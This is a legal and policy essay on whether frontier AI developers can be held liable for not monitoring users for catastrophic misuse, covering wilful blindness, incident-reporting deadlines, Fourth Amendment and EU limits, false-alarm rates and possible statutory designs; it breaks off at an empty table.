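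Courts have been stricter with the owners of physical premises. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of cases against flea markets and landlords. In one, an appeals court thought it reasonable to expect an owner who had been warned about counterfeit glasses to take a quick look at 130 market stalls. In *Omega v. 375 Canal* (2021), a landlord lost even though the watchmaker Omega had not shown that the landlord knew which vendor was selling the fakes. The landlord's failure to respond to earlier counterfeiting in the building was enough evidence of wilful blindness.

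These cases give a regulator its best argument against a developer that ignores repeated warnings. The comparison is imperfect, because fake watches on a stall are easy to spot, while a conversation about toxic gas often looks like chemistry homework. The offences in these cases also went on openly for months, whereas a developer's critical safety incident might happen only once.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

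In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Record labels had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing music illegally. Cox cut off only 32 customers for repeat infringement over two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills (Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A jury had awarded the labels $1 billion.

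All nine justices ruled for Cox. The seven in the majority held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that internet providers now face almost no risk of liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity".

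*Cox* limits when knowledge can make a provider liable in copyright law, but it doesn't change the test for knowledge. Wilful blindness can't make a provider liable where actual knowledge wouldn't. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, a developer that fails to make a required report breaches its own duty, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the developer intended to help the attacker. The *Global-Tech* test for wilful blindness therefore remains useful for interpreting these laws.

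The older platform cases are less secure. Bernstein and colleagues argue that if courts extend *Cox* to trademarks, *Tiffany*'s rule on wilful blindness may not survive, because avoiding knowledge falls short of intending to help a counterfeiter. In July 2026 a federal court in Washington noted the question and left it open. Another court had already limited *Cox* in a copyright case. A photographer claimed that Twitter, now X, had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures, and the judge let the case continue because Cox, by contrast, had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reads that ruling as a sign that *Cox* doesn't protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. The judge had to assume that the photographer's claims were true, so the ruling is weak evidence of how such a case would end.

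*Cox* also affects the incentive not to look. If knowledge no longer makes an internet provider liable, the provider gains little by avoiding it and has less reason to act on what it finds.

### Does "discovering" include what an inquiry would have shown?

Suppose a man injures 60 people with a toxic gas, and two days later his sister emails the developer to say that he got the recipe from its chatbot. An employee files the email without checking the man's account. Checking would have taken ten minutes, but nobody does it until a detective calls in June. California's 15-day reporting period starts in June unless "discovering" includes what an inquiry would have shown, in which case it starts when the email arrives or shortly after.

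Section 19 of California's Civil Code supports the earlier date. Under that section, a person who has actual notice of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire also has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry might have revealed. The sister's email is clearly such a circumstance.

California's time limits for lawsuits support it too, and their wording is closer. A victim of fraud normally has three years to sue from the "discovery" of the facts, and courts count from when the victim had reason to suspect the fraud and could have uncovered it by investigating. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She had suspected wrongdoing by 1978 but did not sue until 1981, and the court held that she was too late. A regulator could argue that a company worth billions of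 dollars should have to follow up a suspicion if an injured person does.

SB 53 provides some support for holding a wilfully blind developer liable. Courts must interpret the act liberally, and the California Legislature declared that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". It also described timely reporting as essential for keeping the authorities informed. A company could defeat that purpose by filing every worrying email without reading it.

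The developer would have good replies. Time limits for lawsuits encourage people to pursue their own claims before evidence disappears, and someone who waits too long loses a claim but doesn't pay a penalty. Section 19 is about "notice", a word that SB 53's deadline doesn't use. Legislators who want a deadline to cover what reasonable diligence would reveal can write that into the trigger, as the health data rules do. The liberal-construction clause can help a court choose between two plausible meanings, but it doesn't authorise the court to add a duty.

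The same subsection of SB 53 also uses "discover" in a way that favours the developer. A company that "discovers information" after filing its report may file an amended one. The word must mean actual discovery there, because a company can't add information it hasn't found. Courts usually give a word the same meaning throughout a provision.

The developer's reading seems somewhat more likely to win, with an exception for wilful blindness. The court in *Viacom* applied that doctrine to a statute that didn't mention it, reasoning that legislators must directly address an established principle to displace it. California's courts don't have to follow a federal ruling on a different law, but they would have little reason to reward a company for deliberately avoiding an answer. If the employee filed away the sister's email because a manager had said "don't check, or we'll have to report it", the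 earlier date would probably apply.

Even the broad reading wouldn't create a duty to monitor. Section 19 requires "actual notice" of something suspicious, and the rule in *Jolly* requires a reason to suspect. If the sister never writes and no other clue reaches the company, neither rule applies.

New York's reasonable-belief wording leads more directly to a similar limit, because the company must still have learned the facts that support the belief. The standard resembles red-flag knowledge in copyright law. Under *Viacom*, a platform has red-flag knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. New York's standard is easier to meet, since a belief can be reasonable before the truth is obvious.

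Wilful blindness therefore adds less in New York than in California. A company that already thinks an incident is highly probable will usually have facts that support a reasonable belief, and the reporting deadline then starts to run without proof of deliberate avoidance. The doctrine would matter mainly if the company had avoided getting those facts, for instance by refusing to open a file that it expected to contain them. IRMI notes that the RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. A developer could make that argument in a lawsuit over the attack, but it would be a weak excuse for reporting late.

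### Whose knowledge counts?

A company knows things only through the people who work for it. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats an employer as having notice of anything an employee has notice of and should have passed on with ordinary care. A reviewer whose job is to find dangerous users should clearly pass on a match with an attacker. It is less clear whether an engineer should do so after seeing the same conversation while repairing a database and not understanding it.

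Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time using several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report such withdrawals and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that large companies divide information among their staff and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

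An AI company divides its information in much the same way. A reviewer may have banned an account for asking about a gas, a lawyer may have received a police request with the account holder's name, and a chemist may know that the instructions the model gave weren't publicly available. If the *Bank of New England* approach applies, the company is treated as knowing all three facts, even if these employees have never spoken to each other.

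Other courts have resisted this approach. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a company's guilty state of mind under the False Claims Act be proved by adding up what different employees innocently knew. That objection has less force against New York's trigger, which depends on facts rather than guilt, than against California's, where "discovering" an incident suggests that somebody connected the facts.

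Attributing knowledge to a company is harder still when nobody has read the alert, because only software has processed the information. Courts haven't settled how to do this. Singapore's highest court considered a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side knew of the mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known. A classifier's programmers know what kind of conversation it should flag, but not which conversations it has flagged, so this approach would help the developer.

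Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which both California and New York have adopted, an organisation is treated as knowing information it has received from the time the right person would have seen it if the organisation had used due diligence, so a bank can't avoid a notice by leaving it in the post room. The rule covers commercial transactions, not reports to a safety agency, but a court might borrow it for unread alerts, which would help the regulator.

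Even if an unread alert counts as knowledge, an alert from before an attack shows at most that a conversation resembled a request for help with a weapon. The company would still need some reason to connect that conversation with the attack.

### Four companies that didn't look

In each case below, the man from the earlier example attacked on 6 March 2027, the model's help made the attack a critical safety incident, and his sister never wrote. Each company is a large frontier developer that reports the attack only after a detective calls on 1 June, and the state accuses it of reporting too late.

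| What the company did | California | New York | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never built any monitoring | Not late | Not late | Very sure |
| Switched monitoring off after alarming results | Probably not late, unless the results pointed to this man | The same, but a clue about him would count for more | Unsure |
| Told reviewers not to escalate, after which one recognised the attacker | Late | Late | Fairly sure |
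| Let alerts pile up unread | Probably not late | Probably not late, but a closer case | Unsure |

The first company had no information about this man and no particular reason to suspect that he was its customer. Even an internal email that read "if we don't look, we won't have to report" probably wouldn't change the result. It would prove that the company had a motive for staying ignorant, but not that it believed its model was involved in this attack. The company might be breaking its frontier AI framework or the EU code, and victims might sue it for negligence, but those claims don't depend on when it discovered the incident. Its position would change if it refused to search its records after a credible tip.

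The second company ran a trial of a new classifier in January and found 40 users who wanted help with toxic gases, four of whom also asked about crowded places. Executives deliberately avoided learning more by ending the trial and deleting the list, so the dispute would be about what they believed. If they thought only that some of the 40 might be dangerous, they weren't wilfully blind to an attack that hadn't happened. But suppose one of the four had asked about the station where the man later released the gas, and an executive remembered this in March and told staff not to investigate. A court could then find that she thought it highly probable that the user was connected to the attack and avoided confirming it.

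The company's reason for ending the trial would matter a lot. If 38 of the 40 users were chemistry students, the executives could say that they ended it because the classifier didn't work. Engineers' notes from January saying so would be more convincing than an explanation first offered after the attack. The landlord in *Omega* is the regulator's best comparison, but that landlord had seen counterfeiting in its building, while these executives had seen only warning signs.

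At the third company, a reviewer recognised the attacker's name on 8 March and found his conversations. Her manager had told the team not to send such matches to the legal department. A regulator wouldn't need to rely on wilful blindness, because the reviewer knew and it was her job to pass such information on. The California deadline would be 23 March. The company could argue that she was too junior or that she wasn't a chemist, but the manager's instruction would make it hard to believe that the company was waiting for an expert's opinion.

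That instruction could also be illegal in itself. California protects covered employees from retaliation and also bans policies that stop them from reporting violations or catastrophic dangers to a manager. A rule that reviewers need approval before calling the police might not break this ban if they could still raise the matter inside the company.

The fourth company is the developer with 18,000 unread alerts, including one from 1 March about the attacker. If the queue grew because the company hired too few reviewers, it was negligent and perhaps reckless, but neither is enough under *Global-Tech*. The regulator could use section 19 or the commercial rule about unread post to argue that the company had constructive notice of its own alerts. The argument is slightly stronger under New York's law because a company might "learn" a fact when its systems record it, while "discovering" an incident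 seems to require a person. A court could decide either way, but would probably hesitate to base a penalty on a message that no human had seen.

That result could change if, after the attack, an employee suggested searching the queue for the attacker's name and a lawyer who expected a match told her to wait until the police asked. The company's failure would then be wilful blindness rather than a staffing problem. A regulator might still find it easier to prove that the company had broken a promise in its framework to read alerts within two days.

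### Directors' duty to have a system

Delaware company law comes closer than the reporting laws to punishing a company's leaders for never looking. It governs the directors of many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. The directors' duty to monitor comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court explained that directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a reasonable system for learning whether the company is complying with the law.

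Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and added that directors are also liable if they have a system but consciously fail to oversee it. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, largely for failing to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the duty only required them to try to prevent such failures, and the bank had a genuine compliance programme even though it hadn't worked.

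In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let shareholders go ahead with a lawsuit over a board's failure to try to monitor food safety. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had given customers listeria, and three people died. The board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and managers' warnings about contamination didn't reach the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food rules and had inspections, but the court held that this didn't show any effort by the board itself to monitor the company's most important safety risk. The parties later settled for $60 million.

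A shareholder could argue that preventing catastrophic misuse is as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The argument would be strongest where the board had no way of learning whether the company was keeping the promises in its framework or reporting incidents, because Delaware courts enforce oversight of legal duties more readily than oversight of ordinary business risks. Since neither state requires developers to search for misuse, a board could probably satisfy *Caremark* with regular reports on safety and compliance, even if the company examined few conversations.

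These lawsuits rarely succeed, and they have other limits as a substitute for a monitoring duty. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company rather than the victims of an attack. The investors and employees who own a private AI company may not want to sue its directors. Some developers also fall outside Delaware law, including xAI, whose owner SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

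Delaware's rule would nevertheless reverse part of the ranking of the four companies. The company that never built any monitoring is the least exposed to a late-reporting claim, but if its directors never asked how they would learn of a catastrophe, they are the most exposed to a claim like the one against Blue Bell's board. The directors of the company with 18,000 unread alerts could at least point to a monitoring system in their defence, unless somebody had told them about the backlog and they had chosen to ignore it.

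## What speaks against a legal duty to monitor users?

A legal duty to monitor would subject everyone's conversations to a search meant to find very few people. In the United States, it could also make the resulting evidence unusable in a criminal trial. Developers can't see how people use some copies of their models, and when a classifier is used to detect a rare danger, nearly everything it flags will be harmless. These objections are strongest against a law that makes companies scan every conversation and pass names to the police, and much weaker against one that lets companies choose how to study misuse.

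### People confide in chatbots

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and sometimes about things they may have done wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an arson case in which prosecutors allege that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Police normally need some reason to suspect a person before they search private papers, but a duty to monitor would apply to everyone who types a question. A woman who wants to know how to leave a violent husband may stop asking if she thinks a stranger could read her questions.

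Some companies scan conversations voluntarily, but a user who objects can look for a service that doesn't. A law requiring every developer to scan would remove that choice.

Monitoring also gives companies a reason to keep conversations longer, and others can then use those records. The Congressional Research Service describes a child exploitation investigation in which the suspect told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user from that prompt. The crime was serious, but the prompt was harmless and had nothing to do with it. Any stored conversation could be used to identify its writer in the same way.

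The best reply to the privacy objection is that a law could protect privacy better than voluntary monitoring does. It could limit scanning to a few subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. It could also set a deadline for deleting records and forbid their use for other purposes. A program that scores a conversation also intrudes less than a person who reads it. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, no employee needs to read the other 99.9 per cent.

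For regular users, that protection is weaker than it sounds. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,100 a year, and the classifier would wrongly flag one of those on average. But the mistakes would mostly affect people such as chemistry students and crime novelists, who might have conversations flagged every month.

### Studying patterns instead of people

Developers can learn something about misuse without reading individual conversations. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests asking users to donate their conversations, or analysing data in ways that preserve privacy. Donations can show how ordinary people use a model, but people planning an attack are unlikely to donate theirs.

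A privacy-preserving system could use a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software would then group similar summaries and discard any group with fewer than, say, 1,000 users. Staff would see only a description of each remaining group and its size. They might learn that questions about a particular toxin had doubled in a month without learning who asked them.

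The same safeguards would hide a lone attacker. If ten people ask for help with a nerve agent, the system discards their group because it is too small. If the summaries are vaguer, it may instead put them in a group of 40,000 people who wanted help with chemistry. It could also miss somebody who spreads six questions over six conversations. Staff could not ban anyone the system detected, because it removes users' identities.

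This kind of analysis therefore suits a duty to find out how people misuse a model, which is close to what the EU code sets out, but not a duty to identify the people who misuse it. A developer could use the group results to decide which subjects to monitor more closely, but closer monitoring would bring back the privacy problem for anyone who discusses those subjects.

### The EU's ban on general monitoring

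EU law already limits the monitoring duties that can be placed on online intermediaries, companies that transmit or store other people's information, such as internet providers and social networks. Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) forbids imposing any "general obligation to monitor the information" these companies handle. It also forbids a general duty to look actively for signs of illegal activity, as the text in Prighter's *No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations* shows.

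Article 8 may not cover chatbots, because it applies to intermediaries, which handle what others have written, and a chatbot writes its own answers. That could resolve the apparent conflict with the code of practice, whose signatories commit to monitoring their models after release. A developer that also lets users store files or publish their conversations could still be an intermediary for those services.

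The AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's rules on intermediaries' liability, including Article 8, in force. Even if Article 8 does apply, the code can coexist with it, because the code leaves most of the methods to the company, which might examine only a sample, and doesn't require a search of every conversation for illegal content. The code's voluntary status is a weaker reason to think they are compatible, because the AI Act also binds developers that haven't signed the code.

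The conflict would become real if the AI Office insisted that providers scan everything. Recital 30 of the Digital Services Act, an explanatory passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, rules out general monitoring duties both in law ("de jure") and in practice ("de facto"). It does allow monitoring obligations "in a specific case". That would probably cover an order to search for one named attacker's accounts, but not an order to search for anyone who might become an attacker.

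Many cases lie between these two. Gosztonyi, Galewska and Školkay, in *Challenges of Monitoring Obligations in the European Union's Digital Services Act*, argue that the act's exceptions to the ban are vaguely worded. Even if the ban in Article 8 didn't cover a chatbot, its developer would still have to comply with the EU's data protection law.

### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government. The police usually need a warrant to search private papers, and courts can exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches on its own initiative, but it might restrict one that searches because the law requires it to.

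The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Assn* (1989) suggests that the Fourth Amendment might apply to private companies' monitoring of users if the law requires it. Federal regulations required private railways to take blood and urine samples from staff after serious accidents. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the railways were acting under government compulsion.

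Other regulations allowed, but did not require, the railways to test staff in further situations, and the court held that the amendment applied to those tests too. The government had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, claimed a right to see the results and barred the railways from agreeing to give up their power to test. Employees who refused a test had to leave the jobs the rules covered. A law that let AI developers decide whether to scan, but required them to hand over the results and banned contracts promising not to scan, would have some of the same features.

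Courts have treated scans for child sexual abuse material differently. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. William Miller* (2020), Google's software had matched two email attachments to the digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Google sent an automated report, and a detective later opened the files without a warrant. Miller argued that Google had searched his email on the government's behalf.

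The appeals court applied three tests and rejected this argument. Google wasn't performing a function that belongs only to the state, since shopkeepers also investigate theft. It had no close link with the police, who became involved only after the scan, and it had its own reason to keep such images off its service. Most importantly for AI, no law compelled the scan, because federal law required Google to report such images but not to look for them.

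According to *Digital Dog Sniffers* (Park, 2025), every federal appeals court that has considered the question distinguishes a duty to report from a duty to search. One of them wrote, "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." A legal duty to monitor users would require companies to search, so this distinction would no longer apply.

A legal duty to monitor users could make dangerous people harder to convict. In the Florida case from May 2026, OpenAI was following its own rules when it flagged a user's plan to kill his former girlfriend, so prosecutors could describe the search as private. If a statute had required OpenAI to scan for threats, the defence could have argued that OpenAI was acting for the government and asked the court to exclude the messages.

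A law that doesn't require monitoring could still create some of the same risk. Park studied the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that expired in January 2025. It would have required online services to report drug crimes they knew about and forbidden them to "deliberately blind" themselves to obvious ones, without requiring them to search. Park thinks courts would probably still have treated the companies as private actors. But she expects that fear of penalties would have led them to run automated searches and to report and delete lawful material.

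### Are chatbot conversations protected?

The defence in such a case would also have to show that the user could reasonably expect privacy. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no such expectation in their bank's records, because they voluntarily give the bank the information. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, makes it much easier to require banks to monitor customers. If the doctrine also covered chatbot conversations, the constitutional objection to a monitoring duty would mostly disappear.

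No federal court had decided that question by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* the following month makes protection for chatbot conversations more likely. The court held by six votes to three that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. The majority compared these records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when they are stored on a company's servers. A long conversation with a chatbot about a divorce resembles those more than it resembles a cancelled cheque. However, the decision covers only location data, and the third-party doctrine survives.

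The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute, may also protect conversations. It limits when companies such as email providers may disclose what users write, and Stanford CIS points to a federal agent's warrant application that appears to treat OpenAI as covered. A state that required developers to hand over conversations would have to make its rule consistent with the act.

### How much may the authorities open?

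Even when a company's search is private, the authorities need a warrant to go much further than the company did. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. An analyst at NCMEC, the centre that receives these reports, opened the email and all four images. The appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, largely because Congress had given it special law enforcement powers, and that it had searched more than AOL had.

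Ackerman still lost in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2020). The court assumed that the search was unconstitutional but allowed the evidence because the centre had relied in good faith on the statute. That exception might let prosecutors use evidence in early cases under a new monitoring law, but it would become less reliable once courts had ruled the law unconstitutional.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that no company employee has viewed but whose fingerprint matches a known image. In *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit joined two other courts in holding that they don't, while three courts require one. One of those three, the Ninth Circuit, threw out a conviction for lack of a warrant in *United States v. Wilson* (2021).

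The courts that side with the police rely on the near-perfect accuracy of fingerprint matching, and no classifier for dangerous conversations is comparably accurate. If a state office opened flagged conversations that no employee had read, that would probably be a new search even under those courts' view. Getting a warrant could also be difficult. The court in *United States v. Maher* thought that a fingerprint match might justify one, but a flag that is usually wrong probably wouldn't by itself.

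A developer can avoid this difficulty by having an employee read each conversation before reporting it. That wouldn't help if the law required the original scan, because the scan would no longer count as a private search that the police could repeat.

### Would safety reports avoid the problem?

Legislators could design the monitoring to serve safety and keep its results from prosecutors. In *Skinner*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld warrantless tests of rail workers because rail safety was a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. In a companion case about drug tests for customs employees, the Court stressed that prosecutors could not use the results without the employee's consent.

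A similar AI law might require developers to look for failures of their safeguards and report how often they occur, without naming users. It might also bar prosecutors from using what the search found. A court would be more likely to accept such a law than a duty to look for criminals. But the comparison is imperfect, because railway and customs workers had taken jobs where drug use could endanger others, while a scan of chatbot conversations would cover the general public.

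A harder problem arises when a safety search finds a man who plans to gas a railway station. The company would want to give the police his name, and the public would want him tried. If the law routinely allows this, the search starts to look like law enforcement again. Otherwise, the police may be able to stop him but struggle to convict him. Monitoring for safety reports therefore avoids much of the constitutional problem when the reports describe models, but far less when they identify people.

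Even then, losing the evidence may matter less than preventing the attack. Excluding evidence from a trial doesn't undo an account ban or a warning to the intended victims. Police can also act without a warrant in some emergencies, although a single emergency wouldn't justify scanning all users all year.

### What developers can't see

The companies that train a model, host it and build products on it may all be different, and each sees different things.

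| How people use the model | What the developer can observe | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Conversations, account details and patterns over time | What the user does elsewhere |
| A business service with zero data retention | Each request while the model answers it | Past conversations |
| Another firm's app, running on the developer's servers | The text the app sends and receives | Who the user is |
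| Another company's cloud | Whatever the contract lets the cloud company share | Individual conversations |
| Downloaded weights | Public traces, such as forum posts | Conversations and users |

Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to keep a customer's conversations after the model has answered. It can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and may be able to keep the score. But if one of the customer's employees asks three innocent-looking questions on three different days, the classifier may never assess them together. If the employee then carries out an attack, the developer will have no conversations to search.

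When a model runs on another company's cloud, the cloud company may be better placed than the developer to monitor users. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral, a French developer whose Mistral Large model runs on Microsoft's servers. They note that the host receives and processes the usage data, although customers often expect it not to inspect that data. The same is true when someone runs downloaded weights on rented servers. If people run the weights on their own computers, there is no large host to monitor them.

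Critics can fairly object that a duty on developers would burden only those who keep control of their models. It might even encourage a company to publish its weights or sell only through another company's cloud. A law could partly address this by placing the duty on whichever company can see the conversations, but that would bring back the constitutional problem. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* argues that compelling cloud companies to provide access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the users have encrypted it.

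Despite these gaps, monitoring can still be useful where it is possible, just as monitoring bank transfers is useful even though people can also pay in cash. But legislators shouldn't expect a duty on developers to cover all use of their models.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in a million is dangerous. A classifier detects 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. On an average day, it flags about ten dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Nearly all its flags are false, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of all conversations correctly.

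Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a tiny error rate among the harmless ones produces far more flags than the ten real cases can. A much better classifier would still produce mostly false flags.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Real flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
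| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flag can read 120 in six hours, so the company would need about 83 reviewers on duty each day to handle the first classifier's flags. To cover every day of the year, it would have to employ about 140. At $80,000 each, they would cost around $11 million a year, or roughly $3,000 for each dangerous conversation flagged. A large developer could easily afford that. A bigger worry is that reviewers who see 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one will start to dismiss every flag.

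If the law made companies forward every flag, regulators would receive about 3.7 million reports a year from this one chatbot, and only about 3,600 would concern a real danger. Human review would help a lot but wouldn't solve the problem. If reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly passed on 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the regulator would receive about 109 reports a day, of which only nine would concern a real danger. Each of the other 100 might lead the police to visit an innocent person, and the authorities could end up with the same glut of reports that banks produce.

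The best reply is that monitoring doesn't have to rely on a single classifier. A second program could examine the rest of a flagged user's conversations, where a novelist's chapters would look different from an attacker's list of materials. If it removed 98 per cent of the false flags and kept 95 per cent of the real ones, about 210 conversations a day would remain, nine of them dangerous, and two reviewers could read them all. This assumes that the second program doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to the same alarming words.

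The figure of 99 per cent is also hard to check. Real attackers are so rare that a developer must test its classifier mostly on invented conversations, and a careful attacker may not write like the people who invent them. But the large number of reports is an objection only to forwarding flags, since a law could require developers to monitor users and review flags, yet limit reports to confirmed incidents.

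### Smaller developers and users who leave

For a small developer, reading flags may be the cheapest part of monitoring. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would produce about 100 flags from the first classifier, which one person could read. But the service would also need engineers to build and test the classifier, experts to judge chemistry and biology flags, and someone on call at night. If these cost $5 million a year, they would take 25 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 million, but only 0.025 per cent at one with revenue of $20 billion.

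Legislators could exempt small companies, as the state laws already do for some duties. The 10^26 threshold also limits the burden, because a company that can pay for that much computing has substantial funds, even if it is small in other ways. But the danger of a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, so an exemption might leave a powerful model unmonitored. Small companies could instead share classifiers or buy them from a supplier, although they would still need people to handle what the classifiers found.

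Monitoring may also drive people to models that nobody monitors. Suppose 100 people a year ask a chatbot for serious help with a weapon, and its developer would identify 60 of them by monitoring. If a new monitoring law led 30 of the 100 to run a downloaded model at home instead, and the developer still identified 60 per cent of the rest, it would find 42. That would be an improvement if the developer had not monitored users before the law, but if it had already been doing so voluntarily, it would now find 18 fewer of them.

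Such a large shift seems unlikely at companies that already say they monitor, because users who object have had reason to leave. Some dangerous users also stay despite good reason to leave, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account suggests. Running a strong model privately takes equipment and some skill, and the model may be less capable than the one the user gave up. Those who leave will probably include the most careful attackers, along with many harmless users who want privacy.

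## How could a law require looking, and which proposals do so?

A law can require developers to look for misuse by setting a minimum standard for their monitoring and having outsiders check that they meet it. Fines as small as California's and New York's probably wouldn't be enough by themselves, but they could be more effective if the law also made reporting less burdensome for companies. The American proposals of late 2026 would add auditors, safety standards and wider incident reporting, but their sponsors describe them mainly as ways to test and control models, not to find users who misuse them.

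### Four ways to write the duty

These model clauses are invented, but each follows a design that lawmakers have used in other industries or are considering for AI.

| Design | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Diligence trigger | The time for reporting starts when the developer knows of a critical safety incident, or when a reasonably diligent developer would have known. |
| Programme duty | From the day it releases a frontier model, a large developer must screen the use it can see for attempts to cause catastrophic harm. An employee must read every serious alert within two working days. The system must find at least 70 of 100 test conversations each year. |
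| Protected self-reports | A developer that finds an incident through its own monitoring and reports it on time pays no penalty for the failures it discloses, and nobody may use the report against it in a lawsuit. |
| Outside audit | Each year a state-approved auditor tests the developer's monitoring, examines a sample of its alerts and sends the results to the state. |

A diligence trigger, which American health data rules already contain, changes only when the reporting deadline starts. Under New York's present wording, the developer that had built no monitoring when a man released gas in a railway station in March 2027 has nothing to report until a detective calls on 1 June. With a diligence trigger, the state could argue that a careful developer would have searched its accounts on 9 March, when the police named the attacker, and that the report was due on 12 March.

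This design leaves developers free to choose their methods. Because it doesn't order anyone to search, it is also safer under the Fourth Amendment than a programme duty, although a very heavy penalty might have much the same effect as an order. But the state can't use it until an attack has happened and somebody has traced it to the model. A court must then decide what a careful developer would have found, with little settled practice to guide it.

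A programme duty applies from the model's release, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. But it is hard to define a good enough programme. Suppose a token system costs $200,000 a year and finds 30 per cent of incidents, while a proper one costs $1 million and finds 80 per cent. With the other figures from the earlier model of monitoring costs, the token system leaves the developer $350,000 a year worse off, and the proper one leaves it $1.9 million worse off. If the law required only "a monitoring system", a developer trying to save money would choose the token one.

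The test conversations in the model clause are meant to prevent this. A tester writes 100 conversations of the kind an attacker might have, sends them through ordinary accounts and counts how many the developer finds. A system with a true detection rate of 80 per cent would fail, by scoring below 70, less than once in 100 tests. One with a true rate of 60 per cent would pass about once in 40 tests, and the token system would almost never pass. The tester would have to keep the conversations secret and write new ones each year, because otherwise the developer could train its classifier to recognise them. Even then, a good score would show only that the system catches people who write as the tester expects attackers to.

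Protecting companies that report their own problems makes it less risky for them to learn about those problems. Waiving penalties, as the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy does, would do little for an AI developer unless the protection also covered lawsuits.

A broad protection would come at the expense of victims because it could deprive future plaintiffs of the kind of evidence used in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on what the company's own monitoring found. A narrower rule could shield only the report and leave the conversations, alerts and internal messages available to courts. That would hurt victims less, but it would also save the company less. A California rule also might not bind a court in another state.

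An audit makes it more likely that the state will catch a company that isn't monitoring properly, but the auditor needs a standard to check the company against. If the law requires only that companies keep their own promises, an auditor will find nothing wrong at a company that promised nothing about monitoring.

### How large the fines would have to be

The developer in the earlier model loses $1.9 million a year by monitoring. A programme duty therefore changes its decision if the fine for not monitoring, multiplied by the yearly chance of being caught, exceeds $1.9 million.

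A diligence trigger needs a far larger fine because the developer pays only after an incident it should have found. Over a century, this developer would have ten incidents, and it would learn of eight with monitoring but only two without it. Not monitoring would save it $190 million and leave six incidents undiscovered that monitoring would have revealed. To outweigh that saving, the expected fine for each of those six must exceed about $31.7 million. If the state had a one in four chance of exposing each one, the fine itself would have to be about $127 million.

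The table compares these figures with the two states' maximum penalties, assuming that a year without proper monitoring counts as one violation. The $3 million column applies only to repeat violations in New York.

| Design | Expected fine needed | With a $1 million maximum | With a $3 million maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
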